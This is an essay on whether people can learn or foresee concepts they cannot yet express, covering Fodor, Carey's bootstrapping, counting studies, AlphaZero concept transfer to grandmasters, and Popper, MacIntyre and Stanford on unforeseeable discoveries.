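At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so an object with a proper mass of one kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Newtonians believed that mass is the same for all observers, which is true only of proper mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. No quantity satisfies both beliefs. But at the speed of an airliner, the two masses of a one-kilogram bag differ by about a third of a billionth of a gram, so Newtonians had no reason to notice.

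Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that a Newtonian's statement is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and neither true nor false otherwise. On this view, the statement that the fast-moving object has a mass of more than half a kilogram is true, but the statement that its mass is more than 1.1 kilograms is neither. Each of the two Newtonian beliefs is also neither true nor false on its own, but the claim that both hold is false, because it is false of both quantities.

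Kitcher, citing John Earman and Arthur Fine, doubts that "mass" needs this treatment, and says he has found no convincing historical case that does. Physicists today usually reserve "mass" for proper mass and correct the formula for momentum, so it's reasonable to say that Newton meant proper mass and was slightly wrong about momentum. But a modern physicist can at least set out the options, while Newton could not have said which of the two masses he meant because he had no way of telling them apart.

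### No texts from the future

Historians who learn an old theory have many pages of text to work with. Kuhn found that the passages that made least sense were often the most useful, because they showed him where he was misreading a word. For example, Max Planck's early papers on radiation mention an "energy element". A modern reader takes this to mean an indivisible packet of energy, which makes some of what Planck wrote look confused. The papers begin to make sense if, before 1907, he was only dividing a continuous range of energy into parts in his mind, as someone might divide a river into miles. A historian can test such a reading against the pages that follow.

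The replies to Davidson explain how people can understand an untranslatable theory once they have speakers or texts to learn it from, but not how they could learn it beforehand. A person today who wonders about the concepts of the year 2400 has no passages from that time to puzzle over and no later physicist to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar asymmetry in Kuhn's later work. Historians recover old statements by setting aside present ideas, but this does not supply future ideas, which are unavailable until somebody introduces the theory.

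The methods of Kitcher and Field also work only in hindsight. Kitcher can sort Priestley's uses of "dephlogisticated air" because he knows about oxygen, and Field needed relativity to see that one word covered two quantities. Some words scientists use confidently today may have the same problem, and nobody can sort their uses with a theory that does not exist yet.

It may still be possible to tell which present terms are reliable. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes a test that physicists can apply without waiting for the next theory. The test is whether they can specify what a term refers to within the range of conditions where the present theory is accurate. A Newtonian who applied such a test might have concluded that "mass" was reliable for cannonballs and planets, and that nobody knew whether it was reliable at much higher speeds. That would have been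 sensible, but it would not have told him that there were two quantities to distinguish.

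## How can anyone learn a concept they could not express before?

Kuhn learned Aristotle's physics from Aristotle's books, and could then think things he could not have stated before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this never happens. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he accepted that people learn new facts and words, but denied that learning could increase their expressive power, the range of thoughts they can build from their concepts.

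Suppose a teacher sorts some blocks and says which ones are "flurgs". A child guesses that a flurg is anything green or square, tries the guess on a few more blocks and finds that it works. Fodor thought all concept learning has this form, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing the hypothesis on examples.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis only out of concepts they already have.
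3. The correct hypothesis has to express the new concept, or it would not be correct.
4. The learner could therefore express the concept before learning it.

The child has learned that people use "flurg" for things that are green or square. But she could already think about such things, so she has gained a word and a fact about how people use it.

On this argument, people can't learn concepts that can't be built out of simpler ones, so those concepts must be innate. Fodor thought most everyday concepts were like this, because attempts to define them nearly always fail. For example, painting something is not just covering it with paint, since an exploding paint factory covers its surroundings with paint without painting them. He was willing to conclude that people are born with an enormous number of concepts, perhaps including "carburettor", and that experience only triggers them.

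If Fodor is right, people can already express any concept they could ever learn. Rømer would have had everything he needed to think about the relativity of simultaneity, and people today would have everything they need for the physics of 2400. Few people believe that the concept of a carburettor is innate, but finding the error in Fodor's argument takes some work.

### Learning to count

The best-known reply comes from Susan Carey, a psychologist at Harvard. Carey (2014) holds that babies start with some rich concepts and that later systems of concepts differ radically from early ones. She argues that people get from one to the other partly through a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after W. V. Quine. Her main example is the counting numbers.

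Babies can keep track of three or four objects at once. They can also roughly compare larger collections, so they can tell eight dots from sixteen but not from nine. Neither ability gives them the idea of exactly seven, because seven is too many objects to track and too close to eight for a rough comparison.

*Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* outlines Carey's account, in which a child first learns "one, two, three, four, five" as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". According to *How to grow a self*, she usually begins to understand "one" between 24 and 30 months. At this stage, she hands over one fish when asked for one, and several when asked for any other number. Over the following months she learns "two", then "three" and perhaps "four", by connecting each word with collections she can take in at a glance.

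She now knows an order of words and an order of sizes, and she notices that they match. Each next word in the list means one more object. She concludes that this continues further along the list, so "five" means one more than four, "six" means one more than five, and "seven" gets an exact meaning although she has never been able to recognize seven things at a glance.

There is some evidence that children do learn the list of number words first. In *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, a study of an indigenous group in the Amazon, children could almost always recite more number words than they could use correctly when asked to hand over a number of things.

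In Carey's account, number words start as placeholders. *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts* describes a placeholder as an empty symbol that people learn to relate to other symbols before they learn what it stands for. Adults also use placeholders when they learn physics. University of Warwick lecture notes quote Carey's view that the equations relating force, mass and acceleration are at first "placeholder structures", because a student can learn how the words go together without being able to define any of them in familiar terms.

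The child learns "seven" by memorizing a list of number words, finding meanings for the first few, and extending a pattern. She can't learn it by testing the hypothesis that it means exactly seven, because she can't yet form that hypothesis.

A defender of Fodor will reply that to spot the pattern, she must have thought something like "the next word goes with one more thing", which takes the concepts "next" and "one more". Exactly seven is what you get by starting with one and adding one more six times, so she already had the parts needed to express it.

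Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) raise a different difficulty in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap*. A child who knows what "one" to "four" mean has seen nothing to rule out a number list that loops, as the hours do on a clock. If she concludes that the numbers continue without looping, she is relying on something the first four words did not teach her.

However, she may not conclude this straight away. Chu, Cheung and colleagues (2020) report in *Counting to Infinity* that by about age five and a half, many American children judge that numbers never end. Among the four- and five-year-olds they tested, those who knew a rule for producing new number words were more likely to believe this. A child can therefore understand "five" well before she realizes that every number has another after it, and the leap that Carey describes may be several smaller steps.

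Carey (2011), in *Concept Innateness Concept Continuity and Bootstrapping*, acknowledges that some of the 29 colleagues who commented on her book questioned her description of bootstrapping. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with her that people can learn concepts without building them out of old ones. But they think that bootstrapping is more than one process, and that people can also learn new concepts without it. For example, a child who sees a hedgehog for the first time may start a new mental file for that kind of animal without defining it.

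The defender of Fodor has a point about the parts, but having flour, eggs and sugar isn't the same as having a cake. Fodor's argument shows that a learner's mind must contain whatever it takes to arrive at the new concept, but not that she could think with that concept beforehand. A two-year-old who hands over a handful of fish when asked for seven evidently can't yet think with the concept of seven.

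Whole communities seem to have gone through something similar. Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, points out that the concept of number once covered only the positive whole numbers and later included zero, fractions, negative numbers and irrational numbers such as pi.

### Adults who can count to ten

If counting words give people exact numbers, then adults who know only a few of the words should have trouble with larger numbers. Earlier studies compared people in industrialised countries with speakers of very different languages, such as the Pirahã of Brazil, who have no exact number words. But the Pirahã also don't use money or units of measurement or keep track of their ages, so they may just have little use for exact numbers.

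*Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) avoided this problem by studying a single group, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, in which some adults can count much further than others. Half of the 30 participants could count to somewhere between 6 and 20, and half could count past 40, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words*.

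An experimenter laid out a row of pebbles and asked the participant to make another row with the same number. In one version the new row ran alongside the first, so the participant could pair the pebbles one by one. In the other it ran at right angles, which made pairing much harder. The experimenter added a pebble after each correct answer and removed one after each mistake.

The people who could count past 40 made no mistakes when the rows ran side by side. The others were right about 70 per cent of the time on rows of more than five. With the rows at right angles, the first group became less accurate beyond 28 pebbles, and the others lost track between 7 and 11. Each person switched from matching exactly to estimating at or below the highest number they could count to. According to the World Economic Forum's *How language affects how we think about numbers* (2022), someone who could count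 to 10 started to make mistakes at 8 or 9, and someone who could count to 15 at about 13 or 14.

Pitt and colleagues conclude that language makes large exact numbers possible. The pattern fits this conclusion well, but nobody randomly assigned people to learn more number words. Those who can count past 40 may also have had more schooling or practice with this kind of task. The task also requires people to hold a number in mind, so the words might help them remember it rather than think of it in the first place.

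Evidence from Australia points the other way. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for large exact numbers did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne on tasks that people can solve with or without number words. They used spatial strategies, which the Melbourne children rarely did. According to *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, how far exact number depends on language is still an open question.

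The two results may be compatible. A person can understand that two rows of pebbles match exactly without being able to think of either row as having exactly fourteen. The Australian children may have found ways to arrange objects so that a match stayed visible, whereas counting words let a person remember the number and use it away from the pebbles. If so, the Tsimane' adults who could count to ten understood exact matches but lacked a practical way to think about particular large numbers. They could presumably gain one by learning to count further.

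### Everything from two operations

Steven Piantadosi, who co-wrote the Tsimane' study, has also proposed a more abstract answer to Fodor. He accepts that the mind starts with a fixed set of operations, and asks how small that set could be. Theories in Fodor's tradition often assume a fairly large set. They might define "x lifts y", for instance, as x causing y to go up, with "cause", "go" and "up" already built in.

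Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, starts from combinatory logic, a mathematical system whose basic operations only rearrange symbols. Two of them are enough:

K x y → x

S x y z → x z (y z)

K takes two things and keeps the first. S takes three things, applies the first and the second separately to the third, and then applies the first result to the second. Neither has anything to do with truth or logic, but a learner can build logic out of them. Let "true" be K, which keeps the first of two things. Let "false" be S K, which keeps the second:

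S K x y → K y (x y) → y

We can now define "p and q" as the expression p q false. If p is true, it keeps the first of the two things after it, which is q, so the expression has the same truth value as q. If p is false, it keeps the second, which is "false", so the expression is false. This is how "and" should behave, although nobody built "and" into the system.

K means "true" here because of how it behaves with the other symbols. Philosophers call this view of meaning conceptual role semantics. Piantadosi compares it to how computers store negative numbers. In one common five-digit code, 11011 stands for −5, and adding 00001 gives 11100, which stands for −4. Someone who found 11011 in an alien's computer could not tell what it meant without seeing how the machine added and subtracted.

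Piantadosi wrote a program that searches for expressions of this kind that capture a given structure. It learned to represent logic, numbers, family trees and simple theories of magnetism, among other things. S and K together can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a mind equipped with them could in principle build any concept that a computer program could apply.

This reply concedes a good deal to Fodor. S and K don't change when the learner builds "and", so they could express it from the start, just as the alphabet could spell every novel before anyone had written one. If a system's expressive power means everything it could ever build, the learner's hasn't grown. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* observes that the argument for innate concepts remains influential in computer models of learning, which still start from built-in parts. One of these models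 learns new handwritten characters by combining simple strokes that its designers supplied.

A couple of operations and a way of searching could replace thousands of inborn concepts, so the concept of a carburettor need not be innate, contrary to Fodor. But there are about 5 million different expressions with ten S's and K's in total, and nearly 2 quadrillion with twenty. A learner who had to try them one at a time might never find a long one, even though it was "available" in Fodor's sense.

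People presumably avoid most of this search by reusing what they have already built. Once a learner has the concept "and", it counts as a single piece in the next expression. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* uses this to explain how people who can consider only a few options at a time still produce scientific theories. It also explains why concepts tend to arrive in a certain order, and why a person may be unable to think of something they could reach through a few intermediate steps.

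People might therefore mean two things by expressive power. One is everything a mind could build with unlimited time, and Fodor may be right that learning never increases this. The other is what a person can state now or after a little thought, which learning increases all the time. The claim that future knowledge will exceed present concepts concerns the second.

### When heat and temperature were one idea

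Scientists can lack a concept even when they have good instruments and years of careful measurements. Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey showed this in *When Heat and Temperature Were One* (1983), a study of the Accademia del Cimento, a group of experimenters in Florence. The group worked from 1657 to 1667 and made some of the best thermometers of the time.

Physicists now distinguish temperature, which is how hot something is, from heat, which is energy that passes from hotter things to colder ones. A cup holding 200 grams of boiling water has a much higher temperature than a bath holding 100 kilograms of water at 30°C. But the bath can melt about 38 kilograms of ice as it cools to freezing point, while the cup can melt only about 250 grams.

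Wiser and Carey argue that the Florentines had a single concept that covered both heat and temperature. They thought heat had a strength, which explained both how hot a thing felt and how much it affected other things. They often recorded how fast or how far the liquid in a thermometer moved, and seldom treated the level where it came to rest as the important result. They did not look for a relation between heat and temperature because they did not distinguish the two.

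Somebody with only the Florentines' concept could not say whether the cup or the bath has more heat, because the answer depends on whether "heat" means temperature or quantity of heat. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black separated the two ideas. He found, for example, that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while its temperature stays the same, so a thermometer can't measure everything about heat.

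To tell whether the Florentines lacked the two concepts or had both and held false beliefs about them, we have to separate concepts from beliefs. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, says that psychologists have to do this, though Davidson thought nobody could do it in general. There are good grounds for doing it here, because the evidence includes what the Florentines chose to measure and which questions they never asked. But historians have to infer this from written reports and cannot test the Florentines as Pitt and colleagues tested the Tsimane'.

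Learning a new concept doesn't necessarily get rid of the old one. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested this in *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions* (2012). They asked 150 undergraduates to judge as quickly as possible whether 200 statements were true or false. The statements covered ten subjects, including astronomy, evolution, genetics and heat.

Untrained intuition agrees with science on some statements, such as that the Moon goes round the Earth, and disagrees on others, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun. In all ten subjects, the students were slower and less accurate on the second kind, even though both kinds involved the same sorts of ideas. Shtulman and Valcarcel conclude that the old intuitive theory stays in the mind and competes with the new scientific one.

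This delay is indirect evidence, since statements that contradict intuition might be harder for some other reason. But the pattern held across ten quite different subjects, and it fits Kuhn's description of historians who know two lexicons and have to keep them apart. It also suggests that a person can learn a concept well enough to pass an exam and still not think of it first.

### Learning from a chess program

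In all of these cases, the new concept came from other people or from the learners themselves. Chess programs let researchers test whether people can also learn new concepts from a machine. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any human player. If it relies on ideas that people have never had, researchers can look for those ideas and try to teach them to human players.

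*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong correspondences between many human chess concepts and the patterns of activity that developed inside AlphaZero as it trained.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned but human players had not. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a set of weights for those numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

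To find the weights, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered and rejected. They looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation the higher score at every step, while minimizing the sum of the weights' sizes so that most would be zero. For plans meant to avoid something, the preferred continuation had to get the lower score. They concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late.

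They then tested whether each concept could be taught. For each one, they collected example positions and took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the weaker version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

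The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In one of the later layers, it took 8,269 independent directions to describe AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 to describe the grandmasters', which suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something extra. They kept a concept only if they could consistently reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of every thousand candidates, about 24 survived the first filter and 17 or 18 survived both.

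Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept in each stage. They first tried to find the best move on their own, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

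| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster chose to put a bishop on a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero's plan was to put the bishop on the same square, but only after moving it elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is better after this trade if Black's pawn has advanced, but lost if it is still on its old square. The grandmasters called some of the moves they saw "something new" and "not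 natural".

The improvement is encouraging, but the study is too small to establish much. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but that standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of eleven puzzles. With those results, the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Only one grandmaster tried each concept, and some puzzles may have been easier than others.

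The study can't exclude another explanation. After seeing a few dozen of AlphaZero's moves, a grandmaster might start looking for strange moves in general, without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players at this level look for strange moves anyway. They could have tested this explanation by also training the grandmasters on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the weaker version of the program.

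It's also unclear whether the grandmasters learned new concepts or new combinations of old ones. Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what some puzzles for the same concept have in common. A grandmaster who finds more of AlphaZero's moves may have grasped the idea behind them or something closer to a good feel for such positions. This makes the example weaker than the relativity of simultaneity, where we can say exactly what people before 1905 failed to consider.

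The teachability filter limits what the result shows about human minds in general. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, warned that the knowledge inside such systems may be hard to understand or learn from. The filter selected for concepts that a weaker player could learn from a few examples. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but any concept that was too hard to teach would have been discarded too. The study suggests that very good players can learn some ideas from outside human practice, but it doesn't show how many they can't learn.

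Some other chess networks also seem to move away from human ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien, which may be right, but those layers might instead hold familiar concepts in a form their method couldn't detect.

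### A formal model of what can be taught

*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) offers a model in which how easy an idea is to teach depends entirely on the learner. A mind in this model has some starting concepts and a set of rules. Each rule makes another concept accessible once the mind has certain concepts.

Taşkesen's example is a learner who starts with counting. Her rules are:

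counting → addition

addition → spatial arrays

addition and spatial arrays → multiplication

An array is an arrangement in rows and columns, such as three rows of four eggs. The learner can get from counting to addition, from addition to arrays, and from addition and arrays together to multiplication. No rule takes her any further, so these four concepts are everything she can ever understand. Taşkesen calls this set the mind's understanding horizon.

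Multiplication is three steps away from counting, so a learner who can only count can reach it in three lessons but not in two, however good the lessons are. She won't understand a lesson that comes too early, because she lacks the concepts it builds on.

Another learner has different rules. He can learn arrays once he knows counting, and addition once he knows arrays. Like her, he needs both addition and arrays to learn multiplication. Either of them could learn multiplication alone in three lessons. A teacher who has to teach them together needs four, such as addition, arrays, addition again and multiplication, because he can't understand the first lesson on addition without knowing arrays. With many kinds of learner, teaching everyone together can take many more lessons.

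In the model, a missing concept is one within the horizon that the learner has not reached yet, while a permanent barrier keeps the learner from ever reaching concepts outside it. If we delete the rule that leads to multiplication, this learner can never be taught to multiply. But the model can't show where the human horizon is, because nobody knows the rules for a human mind.

Taşkesen does not try to model analogy, abstraction or forgetting, and assumes that the rules stay fixed. In the model, learning something can never make anything else harder to understand, but for real learners it can. Brewster's thorough knowledge of rays seems to have helped him misread Fresnel, and Shtulman and Valcarcel's students had to work against what they had believed as children.

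A more basic objection is that growing up may change both the starting concepts and the rules. A child's memory improves, and she learns to write and draw diagrams, so at ten she can follow an explanation that she could not have followed at four, even with the same background knowledge. In Carey's account, learning a meaningless list of words changes what the child can learn next. Taşkesen could treat the list as another concept and add a rule that leads from it to exact numbers. This would work, but someone would have to know about bootstrapping before adding the rule, so the model would include the discovery without having predicted it.

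*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) presents a model in which a person can gain new concepts. Concepts are directions in space, and an experience is a point. Someone whose only concept is the horizontal direction can describe the 3 in (3, 4) and the 1 in (1, 2), but not the 4 or the 2. The parts left over are both vertical, which suggests that a vertical concept would help.

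However, each new concept makes the person's system more complicated, so the model assigns it a penalty to weigh against its benefit. The benefit is the sum of the squares of the leftover parts, here 16 + 4 = 20. If the penalty is 10, the person should adopt the vertical concept, but if it is 30, they should accept the errors. A concept that points in a direction where nothing is left over is never worth adding. Amornbunchornvej presents this as an account of when it is reasonable to add a concept, and does not claim that human minds work this way.

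Fodor would probably object that the person could register the vertical parts only because the space already had a vertical direction, so somebody had supplied the new concept in advance. That seems fair as a comment on the mathematics, but a person can notice that something is wrong without knowing what would fix it. Leftover errors also don't guarantee that anyone will add the right concept. Le Verrier, for example, responded to the errors in Mercury's predicted orbit by proposing another planet, which required no new concept.

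## Can people today foresee the concepts of later knowledge?

Le Verrier could not have predicted general relativity, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought nobody could ever predict a discovery of that kind. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against theories, such as Marx's, that claim to know where history is heading. The core of his argument is short:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
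2. Nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Richard McDonough (2021) illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about farming and birth control. McDonough also reports that Popper did not rule out every social prediction. For example, an economist can still say what a tax cut will probably do over the next year under specified conditions.

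Popper found the second premise convincing because nobody can know today what people will know only tomorrow. That is true by definition, but it doesn't rule out predicting what later knowledge will be about. When NASA launched the New Horizons spacecraft towards Pluto in 2006, its scientists could predict that in July 2015 people would know what Pluto's surface looks like. They were right, although nobody knew in 2006 what the pictures would show.

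People can also predict what a discovery will be, but there is a limit to how confident they can be. Suppose someone predicts that scientists will discover that Mars once had life. Scientists can discover this only if it is true, so for any claim p:

P(scientists will discover that p) ≤ P(p)

Someone who is 95 per cent sure that scientists will discover that Mars had life must already be at least 95 per cent sure that it did, so the discovery would hardly surprise her. Popper is therefore right that nobody can confidently predict a discovery that would surprise them. But people can confidently predict discoveries of things they already strongly suspect, and estimate the probability of others.

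All these predictions use existing concepts, whereas Alasdair MacIntyre's version of the argument, in *After Virtue* (1981), is about concepts that nobody has yet.

### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

MacIntyre borrows an example from Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the hub and the axle, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

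MacIntyre argues that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that saying what it is for the first time is inventing it. He concludes that it makes no sense to talk of predicting a radically new concept, since anyone who predicted it would already have it.

The second premise is true of concepts. Someone who can explain what a wheel is has the concept of a wheel, even if he never builds one. An engineer might object that the premise fails for inventions, since Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines about four hundred years before anyone flew an aeroplane, and nobody says he invented it.

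MacIntyre considers a similar objection about Jules Verne, who wrote about flying machines before there were any aeroplanes. He replies that anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two, so the idea of a flying machine was new but not *radically* new. But the wheel also seems to be a combination of familiar ideas. The man in the story explains it in words his companion knows, presumably by talking about round things that turn on a stick. If such combinations don't count as radically new, the wheel doesn't either. Piantadosi's two operations make the boundary even harder to draw, because almost anything is a combination of simple enough parts.

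But the argument holds without the word "radically". Nobody can describe a concept that nobody has, whether it is exotic or ordinary. This is close to a tautology, and it doesn't show how many such concepts there are or how hard they would be to reach. If a physicist today described an idea from the year 2400, it would follow only that the idea was no longer a future one.

The first premise is weaker, because people can predict an invention without saying what it is. A Stone Age trader could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and that villages would then trade more with each other. He would have been right about both without having the concept of a wheel.

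MacIntyre also has an argument from mathematics, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The logician Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a rich enough system, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could pick out even some of the unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But a program that has to identify only some of them doesn't need a procedure that works for every formula. It could search for short proofs and predict that mathematicians would soon find the same ones.

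Mathematicians often can't foresee the concepts a proof will need, even when they expect someone to find one. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote down his "last theorem", which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand the statement, but Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s used modular forms, highly symmetrical functions that mathematicians began to study only in the nineteenth century. A mathematician in 1700 could reasonably have expected someone to prove the theorem, but could not have said that the proof would use modular forms.

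### Talking about a theory nobody has

People can refer to an unknown theory by describing the job it will do. In many galaxies, the outer stars move faster than astronomers would expect from the matter they can see. A star in a circular orbit of radius r, with mass M inside the orbit, moves at about:

v = √(GM/r)

If nearly all of a galaxy's mass were near its centre, a star four times as far out as another would move at half the speed. In fact the two speeds are roughly the same, so there seems to be about four times as much mass inside the larger orbit, most of it invisible. Astronomers call this invisible mass dark matter. Most physicists think it is real, but some suspect that the law of gravity needs changing instead.

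The phrase "whatever explains these speeds" may therefore refer to a theory that nobody has yet. Someone who uses the phrase can bet on when physicists will find the theory, pay for a search and reject candidates that predict the wrong speeds. But she can't draw further consequences from the theory or see why it holds, so she refers to it without grasping it. Le Verrier and Adams could talk about Neptune in the same way before anyone had seen it.

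Such a description also fails if the present concepts in it are unsound. A physicist in 1880 might have talked about "the theory that will explain how the ether carries light", but no theory ever did, because physicists stopped believing in the ether. "The physics that people will accept in 2400" is safer, but it conveys almost nothing about what that physics will be like.

People can go a little further by setting conditions that any later theory has to meet. It will have to agree with existing measurements, just as Einstein's rule for adding speeds gives nearly the same result as ordinary addition at the speed of a train. Muntean (2025), in *Thinning the Jungle of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that relations between theories, including ones that scientists only hope to find, affect which alternatives are conceivable. He uses the expected unification of theories to eliminate some alternatives.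 For example, a successor to general relativity should presumably fit with quantum mechanics, which would rule out many candidates.

Expecting unity seems a useful way to narrow the possibilities, but that expectation might be mistaken. Many nineteenth-century physicists hoped to derive electricity and light from the mechanics of the ether. Anyone who had ruled out alternatives on that basis would have ruled out Einstein's theory.

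It is harder to forecast how new knowledge will affect society, because people act on the concepts they acquire. Taylor (1972) traces much of the unpredictability of human events to the way people interpret themselves (*A Response to MacIntyre*). For instance, a worker who learns the concept of burnout may resign from a job where she would earlier have blamed herself for being lazy. An employer who lacked the concept could not have predicted her reason for leaving.

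MacIntyre's argument in *After Virtue* leaves room for some social science. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, had objected that if MacIntyre was right there could be none. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, an outline of the book, lists several things MacIntyre thought people can predict, including scheduled behaviour and statistical regularities. For example, a railway company can forecast next month's passenger numbers without knowing what new ideas physicists will have.

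### Theories of heredity that nobody considered

Neither Popper nor MacIntyre shows that any important concepts are still missing. Showing that requires historical evidence, which the philosopher Kyle Stanford tried to supply in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). The book is about unconceived alternatives, which are theories that fit the present evidence about as well as the accepted theory but that nobody has thought of yet.

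Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but this works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Kyle Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds this worry in earlier authors. John Stuart Mill thought there were probably a thousand other possible hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive", because nothing in our experience resembles them. The physicist Pierre Duhem asked why light had to be either a swarm of particles or a wave in a medium, rather than something else. Foucault's experiment with light in water could count against one of these theories without proving the other.

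Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious theories that the evidence of the time already supported and that later scientists accepted. He infers that present scientists are probably failing in the same way. He doesn't claim that these theories would fit every possible observation. He also doesn't rely on the rivals that are easy to invent for any theory, such as the claim that the world obeys the theory only while someone is watching, since they cast doubt on all knowledge equally.

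His main cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. New Books Network's *P. Kyle Stanford, "Exceeding Our Grasp"* describes them as running from Darwin's "mad dream" to Francis Galton's experiments on rabbits and August Weismann's theory of the germ-plasm. The "mad dream" was the theory that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring. Galton tested it by giving rabbits blood from rabbits of other colours. If the particles travelled in the blood, the rabbits' young should have shown some of the donors' colours, but they did not.

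Galton then proposed that hereditary particles pass directly from one generation to the next, and that only some of them develop into a body. He thought the ones that developed were largely used up and contributed little to the next generation. Weismann thought an embryo's cells divide the hereditary material among themselves, so a future muscle cell ends up with only the instructions for muscle, while a separate line of reproductive cells keeps the full set.

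Biologists now think that nearly every cell in the body has the full set of genes, and that cells differ because different genes are active in them. Using a gene does not use it up. According to Stanford, these scientists never thought of such a possibility, so they never rejected it. Darwin also failed to consider that a parent and child might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material, rather than because the parent's body shaped the child's.

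But the three men seem to have had the ideas they needed and failed to put them together, like Jean Picard when he saw the Pole Star shift. Darwin had explained the resemblance between species by their common ancestry, so he can hardly have lacked the idea that two things may be alike because they have a common source. Weismann could probably have understood the modern view in a few minutes. Cells carry the same genes but use different ones, just as every cook in a large restaurant may have the same recipe book and use a different chapter.

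Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, argue that the strength of Stanford's argument depends on this distinction between alternatives that scientists could have thought of at the time but didn't, and alternatives they could not have thought of. Stanford also points to the succession of theories of motion from Aristotle to Descartes, Newton and modern physics. These fit the second description better, since nobody in 1676 could have foreseen Einstein's concepts. The record therefore strongly supports the expectation that scientists will adopt theories nobody has thought of yet, but gives weaker support to the expectation that they will need new concepts to do so.

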